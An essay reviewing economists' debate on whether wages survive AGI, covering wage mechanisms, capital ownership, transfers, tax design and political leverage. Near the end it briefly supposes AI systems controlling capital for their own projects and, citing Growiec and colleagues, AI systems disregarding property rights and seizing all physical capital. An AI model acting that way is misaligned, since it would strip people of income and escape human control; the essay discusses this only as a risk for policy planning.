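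Wages can fall even with constant returns. In one of Trammell's examples, investors choose between ordinary equipment and robots that use equipment just as people do. When equipment earns a third of income, his formula implies that every worker, human or robot, ends up with equipment worth half the price of a robot. Suppose each person has $100,000 of equipment today. If a robot costs $300,000, each person ends up with $150,000 of equipment and wages rise by 14 percent. If a robot costs $20,000, each person ends up with $10,000 and wages fall by 54 percent. The second case resembles the equipment shortage in Barnett's first stage, but it would last, because investors earn more from cheap robots than from tools.

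In another example, wages fall towards zero because capital moves from workers' tools to fully automatic systems, a risk that Korinek and Suh also model. Investors keep moving it until the remaining tools earn as high a return as the automatic systems. Suppose tools earn a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people. If automatic systems then become four times as productive, the tools shrink to an eighth of their original amount and the wage halves. Further improvement lowers the wage more, however much capital the economy has in total, unless the workers' own technology improves fast enough. Trammell told Barnett that he takes no stand on the overall outcome but might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this mechanism.

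### Workers who own no land or tools

These results are consistent with Restrepo's proof, because the workers in the proof need nothing scarce except their own labour. Ten farmers in a no-AGI zone would also need land. If they had to rent it at 500 times the old price, they couldn't farm in the old way and still earn the old wage. The same would be true if tractors cost much more to rent because investors could earn four times as much from robots. Farmers who owned their land and tractors could carry on as before, or stop farming and rent out the land, so they would still have a decent income even if their wages were tiny.

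Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when production needs other finite resources, since the zone must compete with AGI for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. This holds in the land illustration, where wages and land rent together rise from 70 to about 5,040. But wages alone fall from 60 to 30, so workers who own no land end up poorer.

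Tools need not be a problem if investors can always build more of them at a stable cost. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, prove that new technology must raise the real wage of at least one type of worker, given constant returns, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. Capital earns no more than before, so the gains go to labour, the input that investors can't multiply. The proof fails if another input is fixed, such as a rare mineral in robots, or if robots become identical to people, because then labour is no longer fixed. It can also fail if the interest rate rises, as it does in Trammell's example. Caselli and Manning saw no clear reason why new technology would raise the rate, but AGI could do so by making the economy grow much faster.

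Economists who find fault with the no-AGI zone don't all share Barnett's pessimism. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss whether a powerful AI would use up the resources that people in the zone need. Benzell, who raises the objection, still gives a 70 percent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin says about 80 percent. These are personal guesses, as is Barnett's 2 in 3, but they are hard to reconcile with his.

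### What would settle the disagreement

Scarcity of resources should show up in the share of income going to owners of land, energy and minerals, and in how long people must work to buy a day's food. Falling prices for AI products would be a poor guide to it. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) finds that automation raises rents on fixed resources if and only if it lowers total spending on the automated goods. If software halves in price and people buy only 50 percent more of it, they spend less on software and have more left to bid for land, but if they buy three times as much, they have less left.

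How closely AI can substitute for human workers is harder to measure because AI may master office work long before physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy in which AI takes over only work that people can do remotely. In their main simulation, wages rise and then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. But if the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation phase and then level off. In the model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of people in remote-capable work falls. Employment statistics can track that share, though a decline wouldn't prove that wages were about to fall.

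We could judge the direction of technology by comparing how fast productivity grows in staffed and fully automatic operations, and which of them investors are expanding. A lasting rise in real interest rates would be a warning that workers' tools were getting more expensive. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that labour income can survive even as the last human tasks disappear, if technology makes workers productive enough or capital grows enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that, for now, more automation should raise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. That estimate assumes constant returns and offers little evidence about full automation.

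The two sides also disagree about demand for human service. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI with the skills of the world's best were always available. Thompson and colleagues answer that people watch sport because the athletes are human. The useful evidence will be how much more customers pay for a person once the AI is both better and cheaper, and whether they keep paying it as they get used to the AI. Wages in such jobs also depend on how many people compete for them. Benzell's example of work that AI can't take is a Jewish ceremony in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the hereditary priesthood. Displaced workers can't bid down the kohen's fee, because they can't become priests, but they could compete for most other jobs that customers reserve for people.

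## Whether capital income and transfers can replace lost wages

Matthew Barnett thinks wages will probably fall below subsistence, but that most people will be much richer by then. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) explain how both could happen. An economy with trillions of digital workers and robots could pay people far more investment income, rent and state benefits than they receive today. All three have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends with an appeal for software engineers to join them.

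Barnett and colleagues' main precedent is child labour. Farm families once put children to work from about the age of five because they couldn't afford not to. As machinery made families richer, parents stopped depending on their children's earnings, and governments set up schools and banned most child labour. Public social spending in developed countries also grew, from less than 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent now. Their example of what the future could look like is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of more than $5,700 a month. They think people in general could live like that on the work of machines.

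Neither precedent quite fits. Children who stopped working lived with parents whose wages were rising. Qatar is generous to citizens whose labour it hardly needs, but it excludes most of its workers from its welfare system.

### The cost of replacing wages

Barnett and colleagues calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay adults more than $150,000 a year on average. Payments to about 270 million adults would total some $40 trillion a year, or 13 percent of the larger GDP.

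Whether transfers can replace lost wages depends heavily on the tenfold growth. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital and land receive 40. Wages then fall to zero, and the government taxes the owners to pay everyone else the missing 60.

| Output after automation | Transfer as a share of output | Left for owners (40 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no growth) | 60% | 40 |
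| 150 | 40% | 90 |
| 300 | 20% | 240 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 940 |

Even if output grows only by half, capital owners could pay the whole transfer and still have more than twice their old income. But the transfer would take 40 percent of output, which is more than any developed country's social budget today, and it would come on top of that budget. If output grows tenfold, the transfer would be about the size of an ordinary government programme. Former workers would still get only their old income, however, which would now be 6 percent of output and would buy less if rising land rents made food more expensive.

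The difficult case is therefore one where many people lose their wages while output grows slowly. In a June 2026 interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Philip Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, about this case. Trammell thought it possible but unlikely, because AI that can replace whole professions should also make output grow quickly, unless it costs only slightly less than the workers it replaces. Imas worried more about people losing their wages gradually. Automatic exchanges took about twenty years to replace America's telephone operators, many of whom ended up in worse-paid work. Governments found money quickly during COVID, but they may never treat a slow decline in pay as an emergency.

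Slow job losses also make transfers harder to target. Suppose a tenth of workers lose their jobs and output stays at 100. Replacing their wages would cost 6. If the government couldn't tell who had lost a job to AI and paid every worker an average wage, it would need 60. Targeting is also politically difficult. Patel gave the example of a programmer laid off from a $200,000 job. Few voters who earn much less would agree to pay to replace that salary.

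### Who would receive the capital income

Barnett and colleagues expect even a small amount of capital to pay for a comfortable retirement, but many people lack even that. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent held no shares in 2022. In 2023, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of all household-owned shares in public companies, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Other developed countries are less unequal, but wealth has been more concentrated than income in every country and period on record.

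A household with $10,000 in shares that return 5 percent a year receives $500 a year. If automation raised the return to 30 percent, the household would receive $3,000, which is still not enough to live on in a rich country. If it could reinvest the returns for ten years at that rate, it would have about $138,000 and an income of about $41,000 a year. So a small holding could be enough for a household that has something else to live on in the meantime, but higher returns would not help a household that has nothing invested.

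The same problem appears for the population as a whole. Suppose the US economy now produces 100 units of income, and the poorer half of Americans receives 15 of them. If the economy grew tenfold but all income went to shareholders, and people owned shares in the same proportions as today, that half would receive only 10 of the 1,000 units.

Many poorer families own part of a house, and housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Owning a house reduces the income they need, because it gives them shelter. But Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will raise the value of ordinary houses much, since houses aren't used to make computers or robots. Most of a house's value lies in the building or in its closeness to other people. Land with neither is much cheaper, and the $411,000 price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

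Trammell and Patel also expect ownership to become more concentrated. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers to use it. As the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. They compare capital with oases in a desert. If the owners keep digging new ones, water eventually becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else gains. Robots that need no workers would stay useful as they multiply, so accumulating capital would no longer limit inequality in this way.

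Small differences in returns would then grow into large differences in wealth. After fifty years, a fortune that earns 12 percent a year is about two and a half times as large as one that started out equal but earns 10 percent. The rich may well get the better returns, because many fast-growing firms sell shares only to large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. In the interview with Patel, Trammell was less worried about this, because publicly traded firms still hold most corporate capital and he expected the leading AI companies to sell shares to the public soon.

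People whose share of the economy shrinks become poorer relative to others, but they can still live well if the economy grows faster than their share falls. This doesn't apply to people who have no share to begin with.

### Taxing capital while people still work

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They want countries to coordinate it because investors could otherwise put their new machines wherever taxes are lowest. At a return of 5 percent a year, redirected investment would give a low-tax country twice as much capital as an initially equal rival in about a decade, and at 100 percent it would do so in one year.

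Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that the tax would hurt workers for as long as their work still matters. If savers insist on earning 5 percent after tax and governments take half of all investment income, machines have to earn 10 percent before tax. Firms then build only the most productive machines, so workers have less equipment and earn less. A worldwide tax would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still save less.

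He also doubts that labour's share will fall to zero. Unless people and machines become perfect substitutes, that would require capital to keep accumulating forever. Savers would keep investing only if each new machine earned enough to cover their impatience, perhaps 3 percent a year, and its own loss of value, which could be 30 percent a year because AI hardware goes out of date so quickly. Each new machine would then have to return 33 percent a year, however many already existed.

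In Albrecht's model, a capital tax doesn't help workers in the long run, even if they receive the revenue. Savers eventually bear none of the tax, so workers lose at least as much in wages as they could gain in transfers. But the long run may be slow to arrive, and until then the owners of existing machines do pay. The objection to the tax also weakens as full automation approaches. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, once wages have fallen to their floor, extra machines don't raise them, so a capital tax would slow growth without lowering wages.

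### Countries that own little AI capital

Barnett and colleagues call the risk of destitution small only for citizens of rich democracies. Over the past 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment and put underused labour to work with it. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once equipment needs no labour. Minerals and oil would help some countries, but natural resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

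A poor country can tax its own residents, but the largest AI fortunes will probably be in other countries. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) observe that a country's people gain as little from income paid to foreign owners as from income kept by AI systems that control their own earnings.

In the Patel interview, Trammell advised buying a broad selection of the world's shares early, either through a national fund or by subsidizing citizens' purchases. He would also keep some retraining in case AI advances slowly. The fund would have to be large. Suppose a country produces $2,000 per person a year, of which $1,200 is wages. At a 5 percent return, replacing those wages would require a fund of $24,000 per person, or twelve years of the country's output. At a 30 percent return, it would require two years' output, which a country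 could conceivably save if it started well in advance.

Imas saw a more hopeful possibility, that AI could follow the pattern of electricity. Most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, and the companies that supplied it never became especially powerful. The same could happen with AI if freely available models stay only six or nine months behind the best. Cheap AI would lower prices and help local firms in poor countries, but people without wages would still need some other income to buy anything.

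### What to tax and what to pay

Present tax systems would work badly after full automation. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labour. (Korinek was an unpaid member of an Anthropic advisory council when they wrote it.) Suppose taxes take 20 of every 100 units of output, 15 from wages of 60 and 5 from other income of 40. If all income became capital income and tax rates stayed the same, taxes would take only 12.5 percent of output. If the economy grew tenfold, revenue would grow about sixfold, and the $150,000 payments in *Life after work* would use up all of it. If the economy grew by only 50 percent, revenue would fall slightly, while people would need a transfer of 60 to replace their lost wages.

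Raising taxes on the remaining wages wouldn't help. In a longer paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labour can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With ε at 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of output when labour receives 60 percent of income, and less than 10 percent when labour receives 10 percent.

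They would turn to consumption taxes first. These reach people who live on capital as soon as they spend, and a constant rate doesn't penalise saving, which avoids Albrecht's objection to capital taxes. With a 25 percent tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. Invested for a year at 10 percent, it becomes $110 and buys $88 worth, so the saver can still buy 10 percent more by waiting. By their calculation, a consumption tax of 37.5 percent could replace all current American taxes. By the same method, funding a transfer of 40 percent of output would require a 60 percent rate, and a transfer of 6 percent would require a 9 percent rate. The actual rates would be somewhat higher, because recipients would pay the tax too.

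A consumption tax raises little revenue if hardly anyone consumes. Owners who already have all they want might reinvest nearly everything, or AI systems might control the capital and spend it on their own projects. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood compare AI capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it a government should harvest in tax each year. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital a year. With a stronger preference for steady consumption, and capital that would otherwise grow by 20 percent a year, the rate rises to about 11 percent. Collecting the tax would be harder than setting the rate, and they assume a government can still collect it from AI systems that own the whole economy.

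Taxes on land and minerals discourage nothing, since nobody can produce less land or move it abroad. But they can't raise more than owners earn from those resources, which today is about 5 percent of income. That would nearly pay for the transfer in the tenfold case but fall far short in the slow one. If land becomes the scarce input, as Barnett expects, revenue would grow as the problem worsened. In the earlier illustration where rents rise 500-fold, a tax of about 1.5 percent on land rent would pay for the land that feeds every worker.

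Taxes on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, are less promising in the long run. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so plentiful that almost all income goes to the owners of the hardware it runs on. A token tax would then raise very little.

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income ends up with the owners of computing power. He suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns. In the tenfold case, a tenth of those returns would more than replace all wages. Unlike land, though, computers wear out or go out of date within a few years, so the public would have to keep reinvesting much of what it earned.

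Broad capital endowments, or universal basic capital, would give everyone shares in companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for AI firms to pay a tax in their own shares, which would make the public a part-owner. Trammell would prefer that the government tax broadly and buy the shares, so that it doesn't single out whichever company is famous at the time. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their endowments, or ownership would concentrate again.

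| Route | What pays for it | What people receive | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal income from a consumption tax | Spending, including that of owners | Cash | Misses income that owners or AI systems reinvest |
| Universal income from a capital tax | Wealth or investment income | Cash | Discourages investment and drives it abroad |
| Land and resource tax | Rent on fixed factors | Cash | Raises little while those rents are small |
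| Public computing power | Returns on publicly owned computers | Part of the returns | Needs constant reinvestment |
| Universal basic capital | Shares that firms hand over or the state buys | Dividends | May back the wrong firms and pays little at first |

A cash payment also has to grow with the economy. If it stays fixed while output rises tenfold, its recipients fall far behind. Dividends grow automatically when companies earn more, but they might come too late for someone who loses a job next year. Imas would therefore combine several policies, including a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and could guarantee a minimum from the day it became law.

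### Whether people could still insist on being paid

All these policies need a government that wants to carry them out. Unlike Leontief's horses, people can own property and vote, but those who own little could find that their votes count for less once nobody needs their work. Workers have power because they can strike and governments need their taxes and their service as soldiers and officials. In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare the danger to the resource curse in some oil states, whose rulers live on oil revenue and have little reason to invest in their people. Imas similarly worries that a universal income would leave people who depend on it for basic needs at the mercy of whoever holds office.

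Barnett and colleagues reply that governments already support many people who don't work, including pensioners and disabled people. Rich people would like lower taxes and smaller welfare programmes, yet progressive taxes and large welfare programmes survive in most rich countries, which suggests that money buys only modest political influence. This is real evidence about voters, but it comes from a period when every government depended on workers, and most pensioners are former workers whose children still pay taxes. It doesn't show how governments would behave if they needed neither workers nor their taxes.

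Rapid growth would at least reduce the share of income that owners would have to give up to support everyone else. An owner who gives up 6 percent of a much larger income has less reason to resist than one who gives up 40 percent. Trammell and Patel add that a fully automated society would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage them to work hard or start businesses. Taxes could still discourage saving, which Trammell and Patel think would do more damage than it does now because growth would depend on how fast capital accumulates.

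They also argue that political power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed. AI may make it easier for ordinary people to do great damage, for instance with engineered viruses, and a society might find a less dangerous way to keep power widely spread. A commenter under their essay, who co-wrote the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a population whose only leverage is violence gives its rulers a reason to control it more tightly. The commenter's argument is stronger, because a threat of mass violence is an unreliable way to secure an income.

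Owning capital gives people a firmer claim to income than a yearly government budget does, as long as someone enforces it. Growiec and colleagues describe a future where AI systems disregard human property rights and take all physical capital, and no tax or endowment would help then. Korinek and Lockwood favour building up public funds and broad shareholdings before labour loses its value, as insurance against not knowing how capable AI will become. Acting early would also let workers ask for shares while they still have bargaining power. A later government could confiscate the shares, but it would have to take property openly from almost every voter, whereas it could shrink a universal income just by failing to raise it.
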